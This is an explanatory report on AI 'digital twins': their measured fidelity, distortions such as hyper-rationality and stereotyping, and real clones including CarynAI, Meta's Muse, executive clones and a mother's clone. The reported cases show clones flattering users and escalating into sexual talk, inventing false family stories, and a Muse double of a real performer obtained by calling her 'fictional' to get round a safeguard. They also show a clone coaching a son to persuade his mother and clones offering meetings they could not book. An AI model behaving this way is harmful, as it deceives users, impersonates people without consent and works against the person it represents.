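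In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) made both calculations on the Twin-2K-500 questions, with clones running on six models. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance, while correlations across questions ranged from medium to large. A high correlation across questions is therefore weak evidence that a clone has captured anything particular to the person it imitates.

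The other part of the explanation is how closely the test questions resemble the persona data. Peng and colleagues objected that nobody outside the Stanford project could tell how much of the survey the interviews had already covered. The objection had some merit, because Isabella's script asks people for their religion, their party and their parents' education, which are standard survey questions.

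Park and colleagues revised their paper in 2026 and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that duplicated or nearly duplicated an interview question. They also rebuilt the clones with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and tried giving them the person's answers to other survey questions as well. The table shows the share of General Social Survey answers that the clones matched.

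| Persona data | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The normalised accuracy of the original GPT-4o clones fell only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, so duplicate questions had not produced the result. The newer model added about four percentage points whatever the persona data, while the richest data added about twelve with either model. On this survey, the data about the person therefore mattered more than the choice between the two models.

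But the team estimates that the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are an achievement, but they are easier than predicting how someone will react to a hiring algorithm.

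*Synthetic Personalities* supports this explanation. It calculates the correlation across people, as the Columbia team did, but tests clones on questions held back from the same survey, a long-running German household panel. Its best correlation was 0.590, which by the formula above puts about 70% of pairs in the right order. The panel covers matters such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often makes another easy to guess.

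The two projects agree on tasks that differ greatly from the persona data. In the Stanford study, the economic games resembled the interviews least, and richer persona data made no difference to the clones' accuracy on them, even with Claude Opus 5.5. None of the clones predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

The two teams also have different interests in the outcome. Three members of the Stanford team, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company. They revised the paper afterwards, but are still candid in it about what the clones get wrong.

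### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the clones' errors. The revised Stanford paper tested for the same five, so we can now say which ones better data can reduce.

The clones were too much alike: their answers varied less than the humans' did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252). The Columbia team calls this insufficient individuation. Park and colleagues found that the problem depends on the persona data. Their clones given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Those given the interview and the survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%.

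Stereotyping is a more specific error, in which a clone may depart from the generic answer but only as far as its demographic group's. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, which carries the journal's news release, describes this as answering like an average woman rather than an individual one. In the 19 studies, clones with the full record were closest to clones that knew only the 14 demographic facts, at a distance of 0.132, so adding the other 500 answers changed the clones little. Here too the richest Stanford clones did better, agreeing with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction.

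In the Columbia data, clones were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The team suggests that the base models' training text may represent such people better. But some of the difference may arise because some people answer less consistently than others. The accuracy of Park and colleagues' best clones differed by 5.2 percentage points between political groups, and the consistency with which those groups repeated their own answers differed by the same amount.

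The clones' answers also differed from people's in consistent directions. They were more likely than their originals to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and expressed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Park and colleagues found almost no lean towards liberal or conservative answers, but a test for political lean can miss a bias in favour of technology. Such consistent differences may be the most awkward distortion for a single clone, because someone who dislikes targeted advertising could have a clone that tells people she doesn't mind it.

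Finally, the clones were too rational and knew too much, which the Columbia team calls hyper-rationality. They tended to give perfect answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and they avoided some common errors of judgement. For example, people tend to stay with whichever option is preselected. The clones didn't show this default effect in a new experiment designed to produce it, but they showed it strongly in a famous published experiment. This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous experiment, so the clones were repeating a known result instead of behaving like people.

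Zhang and Ma give examples of the same distortion. One question tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's estimates of how many African countries there are. Clones running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Another question offers a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own. About 45% of people typically refuse it, even though refusing is more dangerous, but the clones' refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models for which the paper gives figures. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 biases that the human participants had shown, and the newest DeepSeek model reproduced the most.

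Better persona data didn't help with this, though it reduced other distortions. Park and colleagues found that adding the interview and survey answers closed about half the gap between real people and clones given only demographic facts, across eight measures of distortion. The improvement was between 46% and 64% on seven measures, but there was none on the eighth, hyper-rational play in the economic games. That would be expected if the knowledge comes from the base model. A clone of Henrik Moe could correctly say how many countries there are in Africa whether or not Moe could, and a longer interview with Moe wouldn't change that.

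### What later tests add

A low average error can make a clone look more tailored to a person than it is. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, from November 2026, shows this using the Facebook posts of 125 people who had also taken a personality test. Four models read each person's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that person. On openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population, so the model seemed to have learned something from the posts.

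The researchers then divided the people by their real openness scores. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these Facebook users were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will do well on average. Two smaller models had an error of only 0.47 on openness without reading any posts.

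The study also gave the models each person's actual trait scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. This should have been easy, but only GPT-4 did it convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. Giving the models more of a person's posts didn't reliably help. All four models are old, three are very small, and the posts usually came to less than a thousand words per person, so current models with a better archive may improve on these results. The method matters more than the scores, because anyone who sells a clone as personal should be able to show that it beats the same model with no personal data, for unusual people as well as typical ones.

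Zhang and Ma identify a problem with clones even when their scores are right. Psychologists add up answers to several questions to score a trait, which assumes that each question relates to the trait in the same way for everyone. On one personality questionnaire, no set of clones met this condition, and more than half the questions had a different weight for the clones than for the humans. A clone and its original can therefore have the same score for openness without being open in the same way. Zhang and Ma also found that a smaller set of relevant facts about a person worked nearly as well as the complete record, which suggests that developers should choose persona data to suit the questions a clone will be asked.

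The same study tested whether clones take current events into account. It used surveys from different points in the COVID-19 pandemic and gave the clones the date and recent events. The models usually recognised the information, but it hardly changed how well they predicted people's answers. The accuracy of Gemma 4, a Google model, stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 whatever information it was given. People's attitudes during the pandemic depended on what they had been through by then, and adding a date to a prompt doesn't tell the model about those experiences.

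Errors about individuals often don't cancel out in the average, so they can matter to pollsters too. In the Columbia studies, the clones' average answer differed significantly from the humans' on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The team calculates that the clones' averages were about as precise as a survey of ten real people. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports a similar problem in four experiments at the polling company Verasight. One set of clones came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, a subject of many published polls. On newer or less prominent questions, the clones were up to 12.8 points off. Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has a reason to publish such results, but they fit the pattern seen in the famous and the new experiments on default options.

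### Answers, not acts

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the Stanford result as the strongest evidence so far that a clone can match a particular person, but stresses that it is narrow. The clones filled in questionnaires and made choices in set tasks. Nobody tested them in conversation with someone trying to catch them out, or with a husband or sister who knew the person well, or checked whether they still matched the person a year later.

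Both teams scored the clones against the answers people had given, not the answers they would endorse on reflection. A participant who ticked the wrong box in a hurry might prefer the clone's answer to her own, but the clone's answer would still count as an error. Accuracy also gives every question the same weight, whether it concerns abortion or a streaming service, so a clone could match most of a person's answers and miss the two he cared about most.

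Most of the outcomes in the 19 studies were opinions, ratings and intentions. When a person said she would probably share an article, her clone was predicting only that answer, not whether she would share it. The Stanford games come closest to real acts, because the participants' choices affected how much money they took home, and the interviews helped least on these tasks. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they behave when something is at stake. They propose adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use.

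Surveys do not test whether a clone would choose to act when its owner would. The researcher decides when the clone speaks, on what subject and with which possible answers, but an agent that shops or bargains for its owner has to decide for itself whether to act. A clone could match all 177 of Henrik Moe's answers and still forward his complaint about harbour fees to the newspaper when he would not have.

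## CarynAI, a companion clone that its users steered

Users of CarynAI, a voice clone of the American influencer Caryn Marjorie, picked their own subjects and could talk for as long as they were willing to pay, whereas researchers chose every question in the survey tests. Most of the evidence suggests that the clone went along with its users too readily, though Marjorie soon complained that it seemed to "go rogue".

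### From launch to closure

In May 2023 Marjorie was 23 and had 1.8 million followers on Snapchat, nearly all of them men. She said she saw between 100,000 and 500,000 messages a day on the app (Los Angeles Times, *Thousands chatted with this AI ‘virtual girlfriend.’ Then things got even weirder*, 2023). She couldn't answer them all, so she turned to Forever Voices, a startup in Austin, Texas, for a clone that could.

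Sternlicht reported in Fortune's *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI's technology* (2023) that the company analysed 2,000 hours of Marjorie's YouTube videos to model her speech and personality, then combined the result with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Users talked to the clone on the messaging app Telegram for $1 a minute. Marjorie promoted it as a virtual girlfriend that could "cure loneliness". She wanted it to be "flirty and fun" but not pornographic, according to Newshub's *Caryn Marjorie says her 'AI girlfriend' digital twin has gone rogue* (2023).

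CarynAI took in $71,610 in its first week, when about 1,000 people had access. At $1 a minute, that is about 72 minutes per user. The Decoder reported more than $100,000 for the week, but the lower figure is better supported because Marjorie's business manager showed Fortune an income statement.

The public launch on 9 May brought a rush of customers and some death threats. In a follow-up three days later, *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (2023), Sternlicht wrote that CarynAI had stopped accepting new customers and then begun admitting 500 a day. Marjorie later told the Los Angeles Times that she had set the limit because some fans were spending thousands of dollars within days. The limit applied only to new users, so it can't have helped those fans much.

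Marjorie also said her team was working "around the clock" to stop the sexual content. The service failed before they had solved the problem. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* found that it had been down since 23 October 2023, apparently because police had arrested John Meyer, the founder of Forever Voices, on suspicion of trying to set fire to his apartment. Marjorie said she had ended her relationship with the company.

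Marjorie then sold the rights to her digital double to BanterAI, a startup offering "AI phone calls" with influencers. In their 2024 account of the case for The Conversation, Henrickson and Carlon say the new version was meant to be more friendly than romantic, but users still became sexually aggressive. Marjorie shut it down in early 2024, less than eight months after the launch. Forever Voices meanwhile kept its own version running for some time, so she could not shut down every copy of herself.

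### What the clone said

The best evidence comes from people who tried the clone themselves. Marjorie had told Sternlicht that it didn't engage with sexual advances. In Sternlicht's test, it didn't start any sexual talk but readily joined in, and described undressing her. In the same ten minutes it recited facts about the war in Ukraine and recommended vegan desserts for her milk allergy. But when Henrickson and Carlon tried the clone, it raised the subject of sex itself and called itself a girlfriend who was "always eager to explore". Forever Voices may have changed the clone between the two tests, or the two conversations may have gone differently.

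In WDBO's *AI influencers compete for followers and brand deals on social media*, which carries an ABC News report, Marjorie also shared two recorded clips of the clone telling stories about her family. In one it claimed that she had had to go to a mental health facility, and in the other that her parents were drug addicts. She says both stories are false. When Sternlicht asked about Marjorie's family at the launch, the clone had given the much safer answer that it had no "factual biography".

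Marjorie is the public's only source for what the users' chat logs contained. She said that users confessed their darkest fantasies, some of them about her, and that many logs were too frightening to talk about. She thought some of the messages would have been illegal if sent to a real person, though she doesn't say in these interviews that the fantasies were violent. The clone's replies disturbed her more, because it would play along. She also tested it with simulated conversations, and says that one of its replies could have led a depressed person to do something very dangerous.

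Her account is plausible, since the outsiders who tried the clone also found it compliant. But by the time she described the logs, she had reason to distance herself from a product she had promoted. In May 2023, she said the sexual language had caught the team off guard. Sternlicht wondered even then whether that was honest, because sexual talk was an obvious attraction of a virtual girlfriend.

### How a conversation outweighs a persona

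Every message a user sends becomes part of the text the clone uses to produce its next reply, while the persona data and instructions stay the same length. If the persona takes up 1,000 tokens and the conversation adds 200 tokens a minute, the persona makes up a third of that text after ten minutes and a seventh after half an hour.

The conversation also includes the clone's own earlier answers. Suppose a clone that has deflected every sexual remark so far has a 90% chance of deflecting the next one. A user with no technical skill who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one compliant answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). After that, the transcript shows her going along with a sexual remark, and the most natural continuation is for her to do it again.

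Researchers use the term "persona drift" for the gradual loss of an assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a common explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. As the conversation grows, the original instructions have less influence relative to the text that follows them. Sycophancy, a model's trained tendency to give people the replies they like, may worsen the drift.

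Counting tokens overstates the effect, because developers train models to give more weight to an operator's instructions than to a user's messages. Still, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites significant drift within eight rounds of conversation in LLaMA-2-70B, a model from the same year as CarynAI. A CarynAI customer could have that many rounds for a few dollars.

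Newer models drift as well. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play assigned personas in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, and used standard test questions to measure how the length of the conversation affected their answers. The models became less faithful to their personas as the dialogues went on, especially when they also had a task to complete. Their answers became more and more like those the same models gave without a persona.

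That result explains only part of what happened to CarynAI. If the persona had just faded and left the base model's usual assistant, long chats with CarynAI should have become more like chats with ChatGPT, which is helpful and rather prim. Sternlicht noticed something like this and compared the clone to an "intimacy-ready Siri". But the sexual content must have come from somewhere else, most likely the users' own messages.

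The subject of a conversation matters too. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted in emotional conversations without anyone deliberately trying to break their rules, and a companion sold as a cure for loneliness will have many such conversations.

CarynAI also probably had few examples of Marjorie turning down a man's advances, because the 2,000 hours of YouTube video showed her talking to a camera. Her refusals may therefore have been missing from the clone before any conversation began.

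### Paid by the minute

ABC News reported that some users talked to the clone for ten hours a day. At $1 a minute, that is $600 a day, which fits Marjorie's statement that fans spent thousands of dollars within days. Any reply that ended such a conversation would have cost the business money.

Within weeks of the launch, Amy Webb, who runs the consulting firm Future Today Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that if the goal is to keep people talking so that they keep paying, the system will probably come to reward behaviour that nobody would want in real life. Her example was a bot that listens obediently while a user describes disturbing fantasies, which is close to what Marjorie later said she found in the logs. Marjorie had tweeted that CarynAI would "dump" anyone who was rude to it. Meyer's plan for heavy users was vaguer. Once a user reached two hours in a day, at a cost of $120, the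 company "might" begin training the clone, "in very subtle ways", to slow down.

None of these accounts shows that Forever Voices trained the clone to prolong conversations or to agree with everything. It didn't need to, because the base model and the users made the clone compliant as long as the company didn't intervene. The incentive can't fully explain the clone's behavior, however, because the same problem recurred in the BanterAI version, which had a different operator and a friendlier persona.

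Fans could also pay at least $5 to write to Marjorie herself on Fanfix, a platform for paid messages. She profited from those conversations too, but she read each message before answering and could refuse to play along. The per-minute clone's conversations lacked that review.

### Whether it "took on a life of its own"

Henrickson and Carlon ask how CarynAI came to "take on a life of its own". Some of the evidence seems to support the literal reading, that the clone acted independently, because it did things Marjorie had not asked for. It made up stories about her family and, in at least one test, brought up sex before the user did. According to the Los Angeles Times, it also encouraged a fan to build a shrine-like wall of photographs of her.

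But if the clone had had an aim of its own, it should have pushed different users in the same direction, whatever they wanted. Marjorie told ABC News that the AI instead becomes "a mirror reflection of you", repeating what users say and validating their feelings. Henrickson and Carlon themselves call the clone "almost wholly subservient to its users". People normally say a machine has "gone rogue" when it stops obeying, so the phrase fits this clone poorly.

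CarynAI could also have invented the family stories without any aim. A model that lacks a fact about someone's parents can make up a plausible one, just as the Stanford reporter's clone made up a fall at a college party.

The unprompted sexual talk is the hardest part to blame on users. The operator is a likelier source, since it was selling the clone as a girlfriend. The clone called itself "always eager to explore", which sounds like a character note written into its instructions, though this is a guess that only the instructions could confirm. Marjorie's defence that "the AI was not programmed to do this" isn't evidence against this guess, because developers choose a clone's character and limits but leave the model to generate each reply.

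*Everything to everyone, all at once* (2025), in the journal *New Media & Society*, compares CarynAI to *Rhythm 0*, a 1974 performance in which the artist Marina Abramović stood passively for six hours while the audience did what they liked to her with objects from a table. The comparison captures how people behave towards someone who seems to have agreed to everything. But Abramović was in the room and could have walked out, whereas Marjorie learned what people had done with her clone by reading the logs afterwards.

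It therefore seems more plausible that users and operators both shaped the clone. Users steered each conversation, while the operators chose the character and the price and failed to set effective limits. The clone was still unfaithful to Marjorie, who had expected it to treat her fans much as she would.

### A double made without consent

Marjorie agreed to be cloned and shared in the business, but Vanniall, an adult performer in New York, did neither. In November 2026, Vanniall tested whether Muse, an AI agent from Meta, would imitate her. Meta had launched Muse on 8 September, and it soon topped the American iPhone download chart, according to *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026).

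Cole (2026) describes the test for 404 Media in *No One Is Like This*. Some of Vanniall's fans had told her that they used chatbots to practise talking to her, so she posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting Vanniall at a convention. Muse first summarised what it could find about her, including her complaint to WIRED that Meta lets its AI talk about sex while restricting real adult creators, and her trouble with AI deepfakes of herself. It then agreed to play her.

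When the "fan" asked for a Vanniall who never said no to anything, Muse refused. She then suggested that it look up what the performer does in her work and let the character consent on that basis. Muse refused again and gave a good reason: "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it did create a "fictional" woman indistinguishable from Vanniall, and this double agreed to every advance and escalated it. Calling the woman fictional was apparently enough to get around a safeguard for real people.

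One role-play scene allows an unusually direct comparison between Vanniall and her double, because she had recently been in the same situation. At a real convention, a drunken fan had tried to pull her towards the bathrooms. She refused playfully, then pushed back, and he let go only when she threatened to call security. She cried afterwards. In the role-play, her double encouraged the same kind of behaviour. This was one performer's experiment, with some help from others, so it can't establish how often Muse responds this way, but it does show that an ordinary user could get such a response with what Cole calls "light prompting".

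A month earlier, Meta had defended Muse's explicit conversations with adults, Loupia (2026) reported in *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*. Allowing such conversations doesn't settle whether the chatbot may imitate a real woman. Meta had already had similar trouble with an earlier set of chatbots, described in KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA warned that users who become attached to a celebrity's double could endanger the celebrity. Stalkers had broken into Marjorie's home even before she had a clone, and she now has bodyguards at all times.

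Users steered both doubles, but Muse lets them do so from the first message. No company has to collect videos or sign a contract, because the user describes the character and the agent fills in the rest from public information. Marjorie could at least read the logs, limit new customers and close one version. Vanniall has no logs, and she learned what her double would agree to only by posing as a fan.

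## Executives, teachers and a mother who let clones answer for them

Fans paid for CarynAI's companionship, but many newer clones exist to save their owners time. By 2026, chief executives, consultants and professors were referring employees, clients and students to their clones. The employees, clients and students usually have a practical question and may act on the answer.

### Clones at work

Jeremy Allaire is the chief executive of Circle, which issues a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Sarah Kessler describes his clone in a New York Times article that also ran in The Straits Times as *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Allaire built the clone with Anthropic's Claude and gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and a collection of internal messages. At first it only helped him write drafts. He was so impressed that he opened it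 to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now consult the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before bringing something to him.

When the clone only wrote drafts, Allaire could correct each one before anyone else saw it. Now employees get its answers directly. If the clone gives a lukewarm response to a proposal Allaire would have liked, the employee may drop the idea, and Allaire may never hear of it.

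Lenny Rachitsky, who has a podcast about product management and a newsletter with 1.2 million subscribers, sends some of the people who want his advice to Lennybot, a clone he made with Delphi. Delphi builds text and voice chatbots from a customer's own content and instructions. Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day. Kessler phoned it about an imaginary peanut brittle company and said her customers would be children. In a voice much like Rachitsky's, it replied that she was really selling to their parents. The point was fair, but any competent adviser might have made it, so it is weak evidence that the clone thinks like Rachitsky. He is pleased with Lennybot, though he has since become an adviser to Delphi.

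In April 2026, Harvard Business School launched Foundry, an online boot camp for people starting companies. Students can bring clones of the school's professors into a group chat about their ideas, or practise a pitch in front of video avatars that look like the professors and ask follow-up questions. The avatars draw on each professor's expertise and on the school's research and frameworks, so a student may hear a professor's avatar give the school's standard advice without knowing whether that professor agrees with it. The stakes are low because the managing director, Elise Bates, presents the sessions as practice for meeting a real investor.

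Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at the school, teaches more than 500 students a year and tried offering his clone for student meetings, but it went badly. "They actually want to meet me," he told Kessler. The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), another edition of Kessler's article, describes a similar response to the clone of Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge. Dorrell gave his clone about two million words of his own material, roughly 300 times as much as a typical interview in the Stanford study, and hoped it would answer questions from potential customers. He thought the result was "like magic", but few people wanted to use it. The people who came to the two men wanted a meeting as well as an answer, so more data wouldn't have helped.

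Dara Ladjevardian, Delphi's chief executive, says it is a mistake to think of clones as substitutes for meeting someone. He compares them to books, as a new way to experience a person's mind. But a clone's owner can't review its future answers the way an author can review a book before it goes on sale. The comparison better fits another example in Kessler's article, in which the chief marketing officer of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, missed a board meeting and "presented" through a video of his avatar. He could have checked every word of the video beforehand, although the board couldn't ask it anything.

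Clones appeal to executives with too many meetings. In Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025), Sam Liang, head of the transcription company Otter, complains of being triple-booked and too drained to talk by the end of the day. Customers Bank has used a clone of its chief executive, and Meta has explored an avatar of Mark Zuckerberg for its employees, according to SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals. Job applicants may soon use clones too. Stoller (2026) reports in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* that the head of the recruiting software company Eightfold AI wants to change the first interview, which recruiters now spend checking facts on résumés.

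Kessler does not identify anyone who reviews what these clones say. Some owners may well read transcripts, but reading them carefully reduces the time the clone saves.

### A son, his mother and her clone

A clone can misjudge what its owner would want. An MIT Technology Review reporter's clone welcomed pitches the reporter would have refused and offered people meetings it had no way to book. Offering to meet is a natural way to end a friendly exchange about a pitch, so a language model will readily do it whether or not it is connected to a calendar. The people who received these offers had no way of knowing that the clone couldn't book a meeting.

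Sarah Baldeo's clone failed in a different way. Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist, spent a year travelling for work and built the clone to stay present for her 15-year-old son. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) retells the story she told Business Insider. She uploaded screenshots of her texts with her son, along with documents that set out her values and the family rules, and encouraged him to ask the clone for advice.

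Baldeo's son asked her AI clone how to convince her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago. The answer began, "Your mom very much values new experiences." According to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026), he used the advice to persuade her. Baldeo remembers thinking, "I was manipulated by my own reasoning."

The clone's account of her values may have been accurate, and her remark suggests she recognised herself in it. Landymore finds the advice full of platitudes, and plenty of mothers do value new experiences. But even if the clone had described her perfectly, it would still have given her son a way to bypass her, using the values and rules she had uploaded to guide him while she was away.

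A clone is faithful to a person's views if it correctly reports what they believe and value, but being faithful to their intent also requires using that knowledge as they would want, for the purpose they had in mind. A clone could match every answer Baldeo ever gave about parenting and still coach her son against her. The survey tests measured only fidelity to views.

The two kinds can conflict. The more accurately a clone reflects what persuades its owner, the more useful it is to anyone who wants to persuade the owner, so a vague, inaccurate clone can protect its owner better than a good one. For example, an employee at Circle could ask Allaire's clone how to get a weak proposal past Allaire, and a salesman could ask a purchasing manager's clone which arguments usually work on her.

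The clone wrote "your mom" instead of "I", so it was talking about Baldeo rather than as her, which may help explain what went wrong. A mother who is asked this question has to make the decision, and she would probably ask who else was going and when he would be home. The clone had no decision to make, only a user's request and a file about his mother, so it helped the user, as assistants normally do.

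Baldeo could prevent a repeat by telling the clone never to advise her son on how to persuade her, and to send him to her instead. But she would have had to think of this in advance, and she says of his use of the clone that "that's not how I built it". Owners can write down their views by describing themselves, but to write down their intent they have to foresee what other people will ask.

Baldeo wasn't sure she minded. After her first shock, she decided that her son had found "a really clever way to use it". Teaching a teenager to make a good case is arguably part of being a parent, so she may have come to accept a use she hadn't intended when she built the clone. She also kept the final say, which limited the damage. If the clone could have given permission, her son would not have needed to persuade her.

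### Answers in a chief executive's name

Baldeo's son knew he was talking to a clone, but employees who receive a message from their chief executive may not know who or what wrote it. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) studied whether employees could tell and whether it mattered to them. They ran the test at a technology firm with 800 employees and named it after the firm's chief executive.

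The blog post *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking* describes a test of whether employees could tell their chief executive's answers from a bot's. The researchers trained a language model on his internal and external messages, including emails and Slack conversations. They took ten real questions from a session he had held with new hires, got answers from both him and the bot, and invited all the employees to identify his. About 90% of the 105 who took part had been at the company for at least three years.

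The employees were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the chief executive's own answers and 57% of the bot's. (The paper's abstract gives 59% for the bot's answers, which makes little difference.) With the same correction for guessing as for the Dennett experts, these experienced colleagues actually recognised the source only 18% of the time.

The test was fairly easy for the bot. New hires tend to ask general questions similar to ones a chief executive has usually answered before, so the archive probably contained much of what the bot needed. As with Dennett's readers, the employees' guesses don't show whether the chief executive would have endorsed the bot's answers.

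The other main result was that the employees rated an answer as less helpful when they believed it came from AI, whether or not it did. That alone doesn't prove that the belief lowered the rating, because an employee who found an answer unhelpful might have concluded for that reason that AI had written it.

Choudhury and colleagues ran a second study to settle which came first. They took public statements by chief executives, such as answers on earnings calls, and had an AI answer the same questions. They showed both sets of answers to a general audience, with some genuine answers labelled as AI and some AI answers labelled as genuine. People rated the answers labelled as AI as less helpful, even when a chief executive had given them. Since the researchers chose the labels, the quality of the text can't explain the result.

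This gives executives a reason to keep quiet about their clones, because people find the same words less useful when they are labeled as a clone's. But secrecy can also hurt executives. Once employees know that a bot sometimes writes in their boss's name, they may discount messages the boss wrote personally, and the boss can't easily prove who wrote them. In the first study, employees mistook 39% of the chief executive's own answers for the bot's.

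Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab worries about the opposite, that people will trust clones too much. Kwek's *Some of tech's CEO suite is cloning itself with AI* quotes his warning that a clone "can wear the identity of someone we already know and trust". The two concerns are compatible, because Choudhury and colleagues asked how helpful an answer was, and people can find an answer unhelpful and still believe that it states company policy. The lower ratings also depend on people suspecting AI, and employees failed to identify the bot in about four answers out of ten.

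### One mistake in a hundred conversations

Even a very accurate clone will make mistakes if enough people talk to it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of Lennybot's conversations contain a statement that Rachitsky would call wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a day of 100 conversations is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Over a week the chance is 99.9%. On average, the clone would make one such mistake every day, or 365 in a year.

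Rachitsky might well make mistakes in 1% of his own conversations. If he had five a day, his chance of making at least one mistake on a given day would be about 5%. A clone that was just as reliable but had 100 conversations a day would make about twenty times as many mistakes in his name. To bring its daily risk down to 5%, it would have to make mistakes in only about one conversation in 1,950.

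The errors probably cluster. If a newsletter leads thirty readers to ask Lennybot about the same point on the same day, and it has that point wrong, all thirty may hear the same mistake. For a given average error rate, clustering means more days with no errors but some with many more. It also makes errors easier to fix, because a single correction can fix many of them.

Checking all the conversations would take up most of the time the clone saves. Reading 100 transcripts at three minutes each would take five hours. Reading a random ten would take half an hour but catch only one error in ten on average. A second AI model could read them all, but it would need information about Rachitsky's opinions, which would presumably come from the same material the clone uses.

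The people who talk to a clone may not report its mistakes either. In Liu and colleagues' interviews about social media clones, friends of the cloned participants said they would usually let a small error pass because raising it would be awkward, but would speak up if the error was serious and they were close to the person. Many also said they would rely on a clone more when they didn't know its owner well. Most of Lennybot's callers are presumably strangers to Rachitsky, so they are poorly placed to notice a mistake and unlikely to tell him about it.

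One friend in the study did catch an error, during a five-minute chat with a clone built from 100 messages. He asked for the worst film it had ever watched, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online. A stranger would have had no reason to doubt that answer, but the friend knew that the real person had never seen *The Room* and would have had "a very particular answer". He trusted the clone less after that.

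### How people feel about being cloned

Executives who build their own clones tend to be enthusiastic, but they are not typical of everyone who might be cloned. Researchers at the University of British Columbia presented eight imagined scenarios to 20 people of varied ages and backgrounds. Dongwook Yoon, one of the researchers, summarises their reactions in UBC Magazine's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*. The participants feared a clone might exploit their identity or take their place, a fear the team calls doppelgänger-phobia. They also worried that being copied would make them feel less unique. When they imagined talking to a clone of someone they knew, they feared it would misrepresent the person or they would grow too attached to it.

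Liu, Yoon and colleagues found their 14 prospective clone owners more willing. Most liked the idea of staying in touch with friends without constantly checking an app. Their friends were less pleased, and several said they would feel undervalued if a clone kept up the friendship for its owner. That may help explain why Shipley's students turned down his clone, since part of what a student wants from office hours is the lecturer's time.

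The owners all said they would take responsibility if their clone behaved badly. They would contact the other person, apologise and explain that the clone had misrepresented them. They typically put some of the blame on the developers, but none on the clone. However, they were only imagining an embarrassment among friends, and people may be less willing to take the blame when a mistake loses them money or a job.

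They also worried that a clone might sound like them but say something unsuited to the occasion. One participant pointed out that people talk differently to a childhood friend than to a colleague they met last week. A clone trained on conversations with the friend could be in character and still offend the colleague. Allaire's clone could have the same problem, since its material includes both podcast interviews and internal messages, and a remark that suits one audience may not suit the other.

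Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) held six workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed short stories about a future where managers have clones. One marketing manager imagined having a family emergency on the day of an important meeting and sending a clone already loaded with her main points. Others wanted clones to approve invoices and leave requests. Some participants thought workers might find it easier to raise a sensitive matter with a clone than with the boss, though this would presumably depend on whether the boss could read the transcript.

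The managers and workers disagreed less than one might expect. Both groups worried about who would be accountable and whether they would become replaceable, and both expected to lose informal contact. One worker said that if a manager's clone was presenting results, he would "just leave it on in the background". A manager who sends a clone to save time may therefore find that staff don't pay attention to it.

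Some participants had more faith in clones than the evidence supports. One manager preferred a clone to a human deputy because it is "your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information". But the Columbia study found that clones distort information too. A deputy who is guessing at the boss's view can say "I think she'd agree", whereas a clone usually states the same guess in the first person.

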